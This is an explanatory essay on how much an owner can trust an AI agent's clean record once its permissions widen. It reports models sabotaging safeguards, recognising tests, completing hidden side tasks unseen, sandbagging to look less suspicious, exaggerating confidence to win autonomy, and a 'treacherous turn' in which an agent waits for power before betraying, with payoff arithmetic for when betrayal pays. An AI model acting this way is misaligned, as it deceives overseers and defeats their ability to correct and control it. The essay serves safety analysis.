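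Some results point the other way. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotaging its safeguards when outside testers started a conversation with text in which it was already doing so. Early versions of the model also acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 in a competitive test where the only instruction was to pursue a given goal. In about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real use.

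The cybersecurity incidents look more like a case of exposure. The models had the task and instructions the testers intended, but something had gone wrong with the network connection. The same attack on a simulated company would have harmed nobody. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic also found faults in how the models reasoned.

An experiment could isolate the effect of permissions more cleanly by giving one model the same task many times and varying only what it is allowed to access. It would have to count attempts to get around the permissions separately from harm, because narrower permissions may reduce harm while increasing such attempts. In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, these attempts were most common when the model lacked access that its task required, or when a fault stopped it from working. An owner who withholds a necessary password might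 therefore see more attempts than one who supplies it.

This kind of experiment needs many responses when the behaviour is rare. Suppose withholding the password doubles the rate of attempts, from 1 in 10,000 responses to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 235,000 independent responses with the password and as many without it. An experiment using tasks designed to tempt the model would need far fewer, but the rates it measured wouldn't apply to ordinary work.

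## Could an agent behave well only while it has little power?

A change in incentives can also change an agent's behaviour, even if its aims stay the same. While its owner can still stop or replace it, good behaviour may be the best way for the agent to get what it wants. Once it has more autonomy, that may no longer be true. Economists have studied this problem in people since the 1980s.

### Reputation and rising stakes

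*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so the other person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate advice or doing useful work. In some situations, they can then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

Suppose an agent can betray its owner once. Betrayal pays 1 now, or 10 after five more rounds of good behaviour. If the agent values each round at 0.9 times the one before, waiting is worth

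$$10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9,$$

so it waits. For those five rounds it does exactly what a trustworthy agent would do. An owner who began with a 10% suspicion that the agent was waiting should still have a 10% suspicion afterwards, because both kinds of agent were certain to produce the same clean record. The record does rule out an agent that would have taken the 1 immediately.

Hua and Watson (2022) describe two versions of Sobel's model in *Starting small in project choice*. In one, a person receives advice on a series of decisions whose importance varies at random. In a much simplified case, a hostile adviser can profit from only one lie, because nobody listens afterwards. The lie is worth 10 on one day in ten and 1 on the others. With the same discount factor, and if the adviser loses nothing by giving honest advice, keeping the reputation for another day is worth about 4.7. The adviser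 therefore tells the truth on ordinary days and lies on the first important one.

Sobel's other version is about loans. The borrower may be a friend or an enemy, and in equilibrium the loans grow gradually. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studies a partnership in which both sides have something to hide. The partners choose the stakes together, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. A good type can cooperate indefinitely with another good type, but a bad type will betray sooner or later. If the partners start small, two good types can reach lasting cooperation however suspicious they were at first. (Betrayal at low stakes costs little, so even a pessimist can afford to try.)

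*Starting Small and Commitment* finds that the bad types reveal themselves quickly in the most efficient equilibria, unlike in the equilibrium that Watson's renegotiation test selects.

Hua and Watson's own model is closer to an owner and an agent, because only the agent has a secret. In each round the owner sets the stakes, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both earn $\alpha$ and the relationship continues. If it betrays, it takes $\alpha x$, the owner loses money and the relationship ends. With a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9, permanent cooperation at full stakes is worth 10, so an agent whose $x$ is above 10 will betray eventually. It prefers to do so now instead of in the next round only if

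$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{next}}}{\alpha_{\text{now}}} \le \frac{x-1}{\delta x}.$$

For an agent with $x = 20$, the limit is about 1.056. If the owner raises the stakes by more than 5.6% a round, the agent will keep behaving well and betray later. An owner who starts at 1% of full stakes and stays within the limit needs 86 rounds to reach 100%. If the owner instead doubles the stakes each round, the agent gains by waiting, since a betrayal worth 20 now would be worth 37 if it waited one round.

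The agents that gain least from betrayal are the hardest to expose. With $x = 12$, the stakes can rise by only 1.9% a round. A real owner doesn't know $x$, and Hua and Watson allow for a range of bad types who may betray at different times.

### The King Lear problem

In these models the owner survives the betrayal and can stop trusting the agent. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers a case where that might not be possible. Shakespeare's King Lear asks his daughters how much they love him just before he divides his kingdom. Two of them flatter him, then show their contempt once they have power and he doesn't.

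Karnofsky compares this with two stages in the life of an AI system. During development, people decide which systems to modify, shut down or release. Later, AI systems may be numerous and autonomous enough to take control from people permanently. A system with an ambitious aim, or one that just wants to avoid being shut down, might calculate that good behaviour serves it best in the first stage but not in the second. People can't safely test the second stage, because a realistic test would give the system a chance to take over.

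In the same post, Karnofsky distinguishes this from the "Lance Armstrong problem." Armstrong, the cyclist, used banned drugs throughout the years he seemed clean, so his record was wrong. Lear's daughters may have behaved well before they inherited, in which case their record was accurate but stopped applying.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a machine can switch its behaviour in this way without wanting anything. The company programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in those tests. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on real roads and examining the device responsible. Neither method is sure to work for AI, since people can't run the equivalent of the road test and may not understand what is happening inside the system.

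### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a scenario in which self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but it attacks once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

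The forum page *Treacherous Turn* explains why the change could be abrupt. A weak agent gets more by trading with others than by fighting them, and looking friendly helps it avoid being shut down. Past some level of power, it can get more by force. With invented numbers, suppose cooperation is worth 5 to the agent, a successful takeover is worth 100 and a failed one costs it 20. If its chance of success is $p$, it prefers a takeover when

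$$100p - 20(1-p) > 5,$$

which means when $p$ is above about 21%. As its chance rises from 1% to 20%, its behaviour doesn't change at all, so a chart of its past conduct would give no hint of the threshold.

Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly, because an AI doesn't have to plan its betrayal from the start. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being helpful and pleasant, but later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's post, makes a similar point about knowledge. An AI may learn an inconvenient truth because it has become better at working things out, without having waited for its operators to stop watching.

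### What a waiting agent would have to do

Waiting for power is harder in practice than in the models. The agent needs aims that last, it has to hide them until a real opportunity comes, and it has to recognise that opportunity.

Lasting aims matter because an agent that expects to lose its chance to act later has less reason to wait. In the example with payoffs of 1 and 10, suppose the owner also has a 30% chance of replacing the agent each round. Waiting is then worth about 0.99, so the agent betrays immediately. Developers replace AI models often, which should make waiting less attractive to a model that cares only about its own future. But Bostrom suggests that an AI may not mind being shut down if it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers who investigate trust the next system too much.

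In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues unwanted goals across most situations, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A coherently misaligned model could coordinate over time, for example by taking a small step now that helps it later. But it would give testers more chances to notice something wrong.

A model with context-dependent misalignment can have a clean record until it gets an opportunity to do harm, even if it isn't deliberately waiting for one. This happens if the context that triggers the misalignment is also such an opportunity. Anthropic thinks these coincidences are rare but possible. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after people had used it in several sessions with the same memory file. A single-session test wouldn't trigger that behaviour, whether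 or not the model had a long-term plan.

If an agent that is waiting for more power before it misbehaves would sometimes slip, a long clean record is evidence that an agent isn't waiting. Suppose a waiting agent would give itself away once in 1,000 tasks on average. It would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tasks unnoticed, so a clean record of that length should cut an initial 10% probability that the agent is waiting to about 0.6%. If it would slip only once in a million tasks, it would almost certainly get through all 3,000 unnoticed, and the probability would barely change.

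Anthropic's continuity argument depends on earlier models having been bad at concealment. Anthropic tested the relevant abilities more directly for Mythos Preview using SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task to complete without detection. When the models wrote out long reasoning, earlier models succeeded almost 0% of the time and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time.

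Anthropic also told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only when it was confident it would escape notice. With the most effective prompt, it attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. But on a second, non-public set of side tasks, the same prompt made it attempt fewer tasks and succeed less often at those it attempted. So the model didn't show that it could reliably judge when to attempt a side task.

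An agent could also try to escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. To test this, Anthropic asked models to perform a harmless action at a specific low rate. When they had no obvious source of randomness or suggested method, they never performed it. In another test, an AI investigator tried to extract a secret password over long conversations, and no recent model could protect it reliably.

These results are good evidence that the models tested weren't expert at concealment. But the secret task was given in the prompt, which may make it harder to hide than a goal the model already had. A model might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic considers that unlikely, partly because scores on the side tasks rose by plausible amounts from one model to the next. However, it found one transcript from a different test in which Mythos Preview chose a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

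Training may also have taught the models to conceal some of their thinking. Because of a technical error, the software that scored Mythos Preview had access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model that gets a lower score for what it thinks might learn to keep some thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

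### Do models behave differently when they think they are being tested?

An agent waiting for a real opportunity would have to distinguish it from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether the internal activity of six open-weight models, with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, differs between testing and real use. It separately examines whether the models mention being tested and whether the internal difference affects what they write. All six models distinguished testing from real use in at least some layers. This shows that they have the information, but a model could recognise a test and still behave the same way.

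To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with that awareness in Mythos Preview and repeated a range of behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

So the ordinary test results probably make the model look somewhat better behaved than it would be if it mistook the tests for real use. Training may have caused this difference without any strategy on the model's part, by making it more careful with prompts that resemble safety tests, much as Volkswagen's engines responded to laboratory conditions without any plan.

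The limited effect on deception and power-seeking is mildly reassuring. But suppressing the activity may not fully convince a model that a situation is real, and Anthropic didn't use the method in its most realistic test sessions. A patient agent might also behave well in situations it believes are real, because most of them offer nothing worth the risk. To test whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity, researchers would have to vary how much it could gain by misbehaving as well as whether it thinks it is being tested.

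Anthropic relies mainly on monitored use by its own staff. Test awareness can't distort this evidence because the work is real. But the staff can still correct or withdraw the model, so they only see how it behaves while people have power over it.

### When autonomy depends on stated confidence

An agent's incentives can also change in a much more ordinary way, without any waiting or takeover. Suppose an owner lets an agent act alone whenever it reports a high enough chance of success. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that gains from accurate reports and also from approval. If its true chance of success is $p$ and it reports $r$, its payoff is

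$$V(r) = -w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r)\,R.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reports. In the second, $q(r)$ is the chance of approval and $R$ is the task's reward. The weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set how much accuracy and autonomy matter to the agent. If the owner approves everything, or nothing, $q$ is constant and the agent does best by reporting honestly. When approval depends on the report, some agents gain by exaggerating.

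Suppose the owner approves only tasks with a reported chance of success of at least 70%, with $w_C = 1$ and approval worth 0.04 to the agent. If the agent's chance of success is 60%, the penalty for claiming 70% is 0.01, so it exaggerates. If its chance is 40%, the penalty would be 0.09, so it reports honestly and the owner turns it down. The owner thinks the rule admits only tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, but it admits everything above 50%. The owner couldn't learn this from a record of honest reports made before the rule was introduced, even though the agent's payoff formula is the same.

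The trilemma is that no agent can fully achieve three goals at once if its best action on some tasks has too low a chance of success to earn approval honestly:

- helpfulness, which means choosing the most rewarding action
- calibration, which means reporting the true chance of success
- autonomy, which means getting approval every time

If approval depends on a sharp threshold, an agent can achieve any two of being honest, being helpful and always winning approval. An honest and helpful agent will sometimes have to ask for help, and a helpful agent that always wins approval has to exaggerate. An honest agent can always win approval by choosing a safer version of each task, if one is available, but this makes it less helpful.

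The owner can compensate by setting the threshold higher than the standard it wants. In the example, a threshold of 90% admits exactly the tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, because exaggerating from 70% to 90% carries a penalty of 0.04. To set the threshold correctly, the owner must know how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth more than 0.09 to the agent, even a threshold of 100% admits some tasks that the owner wants to reject.

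Exaggeration also takes time to detect. According to a bound in the paper, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with error rates of 5%, but a 5-point exaggeration could need about 2,400. An ordinary calibration check can miss the problem. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have 55%. If the agent reports 75% every time, it is right on average and passes the check. A 70% threshold then approves all its work, including the tasks with a 55% chance of success.

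Lovén and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. They used Best-of-N selection, which generates up to 32 answers to each task and keeps the one with the highest score. The score penalised inaccurate confidence and gave a bonus for clearing a threshold. They ran 540 combinations of sample size, bonus, threshold and random seed.

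Choosing the best of 32 answers with no bonus halved the calibration error, from about 0.55 to 0.27. Adding the largest bonus raised the error by 41%, though it stayed well below the error for single answers. When the threshold was 70%, the model's confidence was between 70% and 80% for 65.8% of the selected answers to tasks it got right less than 70% of the time. That share was 18.6% when the model generated only one answer. The main results held for two other models.

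But the scoring rule rewarded answers above the threshold, so their selection isn't surprising. The model learned nothing during the experiment, and the score used the correct answers, which an owner usually won't have when deciding whether to approve an action. The experiment measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, because its stated confidence was useless: in an earlier run, the model said it was 100% certain of 93% of the selected answers and 95% certain of the rest. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training a model with such rewards would teach it to exaggerate in the same way.

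## How much should an old record count after permissions change?

Even if an agent isn't waiting for more power and reports its confidence honestly, its owner has to decide how much of its record to count when its permissions widen. The owner could keep the whole record, which assumes that nothing important has changed, or discard it and start from zero after every change. Statisticians have developed ways to count part of an old record, mostly for medicine and self-driving cars.

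### The rule of three

If an agent fails at a constant rate $p$ and its tasks are independent, its chance of completing $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a clean record of $n$ tasks rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, when $n$ is above 30. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

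An agent that has done 1,000 tasks without a harmful failure therefore has an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on its rate of harmful failure, but only for the mix of tasks it has been doing. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 50 of the tasks were hard, the bound for hard tasks is 3/50, or 6%. If hard tasks then become 30% of the work, they alone could contribute a failure rate of up to 0.3 × 6% = 1.8%, six times the old bound for all tasks.

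The 1.8% is also an upper bound on the failure rate across all the new work. Any combination of failure rates that came to more than 1.8% on the new mix would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record. A clean run of 167 tasks from the new mix, about 50 of them hard, would support the same bound. So most of the 1,000 old tasks add almost nothing to what the owner knows about the new work.

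### Reweighting old results

When the record contains some failures, the owner can estimate the new failure rate by reweighting. The owner takes the old failure rate in each kind of situation and multiplies it by how often that situation will now arise:

$$\text{estimated new rate} = \sum_s p_{\text{new}}(s)\, f_{\text{old}}(s).$$

In the worked example at the start, reweighting to 30% hard tasks gives 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%. That is correct if the reviewer stays, but the true rate is 3.35% if the reviewer leaves. Reweighting updates how often each situation arises but keeps the old chance of an error in each one and the old chance that somebody stops the error.

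The estimate is also noisier than you would expect from a record of 1,000 tasks, because each old hard task now counts six times as much. A single failure on one of the 50 hard tasks adds 0.1 percentage points to the old failure rate but 0.6 points to the estimate for the new mix.

Reweighting also assumes that "hard" means the same thing before and after the permissions change. If the owner held back the worst jobs while the agent was new, the hard tasks in the old record were easier than the ones it may get now. Dividing the hard tasks into narrower groups makes the comparison fairer but leaves less evidence in each group. With five groups of 10 tasks and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each group is 26%.

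Reweighting an old record can't account for situations it never contained. Suppose 2% of the new work involves production databases that the agent previously had no permission to touch. The record can't rule out that the agent might fail every time on this work, which would add 2 percentage points to its overall failure rate, more than the bound for everything else. Similarly, Waymo's street miles included no closed freeway lanes, and a record of vetoed actions doesn't include what would have happened if they had gone ahead.

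### Conservative Bayesian inference

An owner may have reasons to think that the new conditions are easier, or at least no harder. Neither method above uses those reasons, but Bayesian statistics can. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the data come in, and updates it with the data. Few people can justify a complete prior, though. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that when there are no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on the parts of the prior that someone assumed without evidence.

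In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs, then reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the method to a self-driving car that has worked in a city in winter and will now work there in summer. The roads are the same, but they treat an operating domain as a distribution over scenarios, so a change in how often it rains makes it a different domain. The steps are:

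1. Choose the claim to test. Here it is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.
2. State a belief about each season separately. They assume 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
3. State a belief about the change. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.
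4. Add the record, which is some number of winter scenarios and some number of summer scenarios, all without a failure.
5. Find the prior that fits steps 2 and 3 and gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

The last step is easiest to see with summer data alone. The belief in step 2 leaves a 20% chance that the failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, without saying how far above. The worst case puts all of that 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but failures are as rare as possible. It puts the other 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000. After $n$ clean summer scenarios, the confidence is

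$$C = \frac{0.8\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.8\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.2\,(1-0.001)^n}.$$

This starts at 80% and reaches 95% after about 1,730 scenarios. The rule of three would require 3,000, so the prior belief reduces the testing needed by about 1,270 scenarios.

Winter data help less because of the 10% doubt in step 3. The hardest case to rule out is a car that is almost perfect in winter and just misses the target in summer. We would expect such a car to have a clean winter, so no amount of clean winter driving is evidence against this case.

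With 200 clean summer scenarios, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 84.4% if there is no winter record and 89.9% if there are 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, an exchange rate of roughly eight to one. (The formula above gives 82.7% where they report 84.4%, and the paper leaves out its proof, so these numbers are best taken as a rough illustration.)

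### How much a small doubt costs

The exchange rate depends heavily on the belief about the change. Zhao and colleagues show this with a car that moves from city A to city B. The claim is that its rate of fatalities is no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the assessor wants 95% confidence. By the rule of three, that would take 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers in city A needs only 69 million miles there. Once the car has driven those miles, the distance it still has to drive in city B is:

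| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the assessor needs more miles in B than were needed in A starting from scratch, which looks absurd. This happens because the assessor's strong belief about safety is only about A, and it applies to B only through a comparison that the assessor partly doubts. In the winter and summer example, by contrast, the assessor has a separate belief about each season.

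A longer record in A can even increase the number of miles needed in B. With 80% confidence and ten billion clean miles in A, the same formula requires about 260 million miles in B. Such a record is too good even for a car that is 100 times safer than human drivers. It is more likely that A is exceptionally safe for this car, in which case B may well be worse. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. An agent that never fails in a huge number of supervised tasks might similarly have had very easy tasks or a very good reviewer.

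### When the new conditions are harder

The car in the August paper moves from winter to summer, so its conditions get easier, but more autonomy often makes an agent's conditions harder. In the example with 1,000 clean tasks, the share of hard tasks rises from 5% to 30%, so the owner has no good reason to be 90% confident that the new work is no worse. In the two-city model, once that confidence drops to 10%, the method can't guarantee any confidence in the claim about B, however long the record in A is.

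The owner could replace "no worse" with a weaker belief, such as "at most six times worse". In the example, the kind of task that grows the most becomes six times as common. If the failure rate for each kind of task stays the same, the overall rate can't rise by more than a factor of six. The 1,000 old tasks then count as 167 new ones, which matches the 1.8% bound.

Removing a reviewer who stopped 80% of errors could multiply the failure rate by another factor of five. The limit then becomes thirtyfold, the 1,000 tasks count as about 33, and the bound rises to 9%. The owner would need better evidence for the 80% than a log of vetoes. If the new permissions bring tasks of a kind the agent has never done, the record provides no basis for choosing any factor.

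Some statisticians object to this much caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends putting all available information into the prior and reporting the full range of uncertainty. It warns that a cautious upper bound can mislead when used in later calculations. For example, an owner with 100 clean supervised tasks might take the upper bound of 3% as the agent's old failure rate. If the agent then fails 2% of the time without a reviewer, removing the reviewer looks like an improvement, even though the true old rate may have been close to zero.

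Zhao and colleagues accept part of this. They show that the worst-case prior for one question isn't the worst case for another, and that reusing it can give dangerously optimistic answers. They propose working out a new worst case for each question. This protects an owner from overconfidence in the particular claim, but it doesn't provide the best guess an owner usually needs when choosing between two agents.

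### After the first failure

The calculations for cars all assumed a record without failures. After a failure, the detail in the log matters a great deal. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse one records only that the monitor failed.

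While the record is clean, the monitor needs the same number of correct decisions either way. After one failure, the numbers can differ enormously. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To restore 95% confidence in the original claim, it needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the assessor takes the kind of failure into account, but about a thousandth as many if the assessor has the coarse log.

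Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference, so the one with less information ends up less cautious. Suppose an assessor believes that a good monitor may raise false alarms but would almost never miss a danger. One missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the log records only a "failure", the assessor can still suppose it was a false alarm, which a good monitor might raise. If the assessor's beliefs allow a good monitor to have no chance of one kind of failure, then after a failure of that kind, no finite number of successes is guaranteed to restore confidence.

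An agent's log can omit the same distinction. "Task failed" might mean that the agent gave up and asked for help, or that it deleted files it had been told to keep. An owner who no longer knows which happened can follow Salako and Muhammad's advice for missing detail, which is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest.

They also test the assumption that outcomes are independent. If the assessor doubts this at all, a longer clean record raises the guaranteed confidence at first but eventually lowers it, because a long run of successes can come from a long spell of easy conditions. The main results apply only while the software and its surroundings stay the same. An owner who widens permissions after a failure would need a model that accounts for the missing detail and the changed conditions together.

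### What happened to promoted sales workers

Companies have long made this kind of decision about people. The Peter Principle, from a satirical 1969 book, holds that employees rise until they reach a job they are bad at. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested a version of it on sales workers, whose past performance is unusually easy to measure. Their data, from 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011, covered 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers. They judged managers by comparing how much the same subordinate sold under different managers.

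A worker with twice the sales of a colleague was 32% more likely to become a manager in a given month. But among the new managers, those with twice the earlier sales had 6.1% lower sales per subordinate. That estimate is just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Among managers whose subordinates were all new to them, the estimate is slightly larger and is significant at that level.

This comparison suffers from selective labels, because nobody knows how the workers who stayed in sales would have done as managers. Weak sellers who got promoted may have had other strengths that their bosses could see. Much as bail researchers use lenient judges, Benson and colleagues used months when a firm promoted many people, including some who would otherwise have just missed out. Among these borderline promotions, the weakest third of sellers made the best managers and the strongest third made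 the worst.

The firms' records of shared sales credit were more useful than their sales totals. Workers who had shared credit with more colleagues seemed to become better managers, but firms were less likely to promote them. The link to better management was statistically weaker than the link to promotion, and Benson and colleagues call it suggestive. An agent's owner might similarly learn more from a few old tasks that resemble the new work than from the overall success rate.

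Benson and colleagues estimate that subordinates would have sold about 30% more if firms had promoted each team's best predicted manager. That figure ignores what firms might lose if good sales no longer led to promotion. Firms seemed to know that sales were a poor guide to management ability, since those whose managers ran larger teams gave sales less weight. They may have accepted worse managers to keep their sales staff motivated, but the owner of a software agent usually doesn't have that reason to reward past performance with more autonomy.

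### Regression to the mean

People can do worse after a promotion even if the new job requires the same skills. Lazear (2004), in *The Peter Principle*, explains this as regression to the mean. A worker's results combine lasting ability with luck. Firms promote people whose results pass some standard, and those people have had better luck than average. Their luck in the next period will be average, so their results tend to fall.

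Lazear gives an extreme example in which a firm promotes everyone who gets three heads in three coin tosses. One person in eight passes, and when those people try again, only one in eight of them succeeds, even though none of them has become worse at tossing coins.

A firm can allow for this by raising its standard for promotion. In another example, ability and luck vary equally among workers, average ability is 0, and the higher job suits anyone with ability above 2. On average, half of an unusually good result is luck, so the firm should promote only people whose results are above about 4. Their results will still fall afterwards, even though the promotions were sensible.

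The same effect undermines the rule of three when an owner picks the best of several agents. Suppose 20 agents all fail 3% of the time and each tries 100 tasks. Each agent has about a 5% chance of a clean record, which matches the rule. But there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record, and the owner who promotes it will believe its failure rate is below 3%. Choosing the best of many backtests causes the same problem.

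Regression to the mean is different from a change of task, although both look like a good record followed by a bad one. Lazear also considers a version in which part of each worker's ability is specific to the old job. That gives several ways to tell the two apart:

| | The old results were partly luck | The new job needs different skills |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted workers who return to the old job | Do worse than their old record | Do as well as before |
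| Workers who weren't promoted | Improve on average | Stay about the same |
| The best performers in the old job | Still tend to do best in the new one | May do no better than others, or worse |

Benson and colleagues reject luck as the main explanation for their results because of the last row. The top sellers made worse managers than the weaker sellers did. If luck were the only cause, the top sellers would have been less impressive managers than their sales suggested, but still better than the weaker sellers.

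Both effects can affect the same agent, and an owner can measure each. Suppose an owner chooses an agent because it completed 100 tasks without a failure. The owner widens its permissions and finds that it now fails 5% of the time. The owner then gives it 1,000 fresh tasks of the old kind, with the old permissions and the old reviewer, and it fails on 20 of them. Its failure rate under the old conditions was therefore about 2% all along, and the new conditions added about three percentage points. More testing before the permissions changed would have revealed the 2% rate, but the owner could have found the additional failures only by testing the agent under the new conditions.

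## How can autonomy be widened so that each step tests the next?

The owner in the last example learned about the extra three percentage points by giving the agent its new permissions on all its work. With staged deployment, an owner widens permissions step by step, with a test or decision between steps, and can learn the same thing from fewer failures. California does this with its permit phases, and the EU does it with its limits on new trading algorithms.

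Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, doctors review only a random sample.

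Phase one shows how often doctors disagree with the system. Phase two shows whether they can catch an error after the fact, which matters once nobody approves renewals in advance. Accounts differ on how long each phase lasts. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), doctors review the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the figure as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error rule out only serious-error rates above 1.2%.

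### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) offer a way to choose the size of each step. Nobody can drive enough test miles to prove that a self-driving car will be safe over its lifetime, so they consider the probability that the system will get through its next stretch of operation without a mishap. If a small first stage goes well, that probability rises, which can justify a larger stage.

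The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The owner states one belief, the probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, nobody knows how often the fault would cause a mishap, so the method assumes whatever frequency gives the lowest confidence. Let the next stage be $k$ times as large as all operation so far, and let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would have a clean record up to now. Then

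$$\text{chance of no mishap in the next stage} = \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x},$$

and the owner uses the lowest value this can take for any $x$ between 0 and 1.

With $P$ at 90% and $k$ at 5, the lowest value is 94%. The worst case is a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but has only a 16% chance of staying hidden through the next stage. The owner can also fix the confidence at 95% and ask how large a stage each prior belief will support:

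| Size of the next stage, compared with all operation so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as large | 50% |
| The same size | 82% |
| 3 times as large | 90% |
| 10 times as large | 93% |
| 100 times as large | 95% |

An owner who is 90% sure that an agent has no dangerous fault could follow 1,000 clean actions with 3,000 more. If those are also clean, the record grows to 4,000 actions and the next stage can be 12,000. In the last row, the prior confidence has to be about as high as the resulting confidence, so the record adds almost nothing.

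Bishop and colleagues also work through a fleet of test cars. The developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is negligible for a short trial, and wants a 90% chance of avoiding a mishap, which allows $k = 3$. One car drives for a month, then three cars, then nine. That makes 13 car-months without a mishap and supports another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. (The calculation can't justify the first month. With no record, the guaranteed confidence is only the 80% that the developer started with.)

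A growing fleet uses up the allowance faster. In another example, five vehicles run for 24 months, and their record gives enough confidence to run a fleet of that size for about ten more years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the same allowance lasts about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the remaining allowance never falls below 15.4 months. Software agents are much quicker to copy than cars, so an owner should measure the allowance in actions instead of weeks.

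All this assumes that the next stage involves the same mix of situations as the record. An owner can therefore use bootstrapping to decide how quickly to scale up work the agent already does, but has to start a new count when giving the agent a new permission.

### Trial runs without effect

The owner can start that count before granting the permission, by running the agent on live work and logging what it would have done. Engineers call this shadow mode, and doctors call it a silent trial. It tests the agent on current work instead of old test cases. It also lets the agent propose actions that a reviewer would normally veto, without anyone having to allow them.

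In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which of babies' swollen kidneys will need surgery. On held-out cases from the original data, it had a 90% chance of ranking a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. On new patients between August and December 2020, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, and its chance of ranking a pair correctly was 50%, no better than guessing.

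The team first suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers converted them, the figure rose to 85%, and a retrained version reached 91% in a second silent trial. The doctors treating these babies never saw the predictions, so the broken version didn't affect anyone's care.

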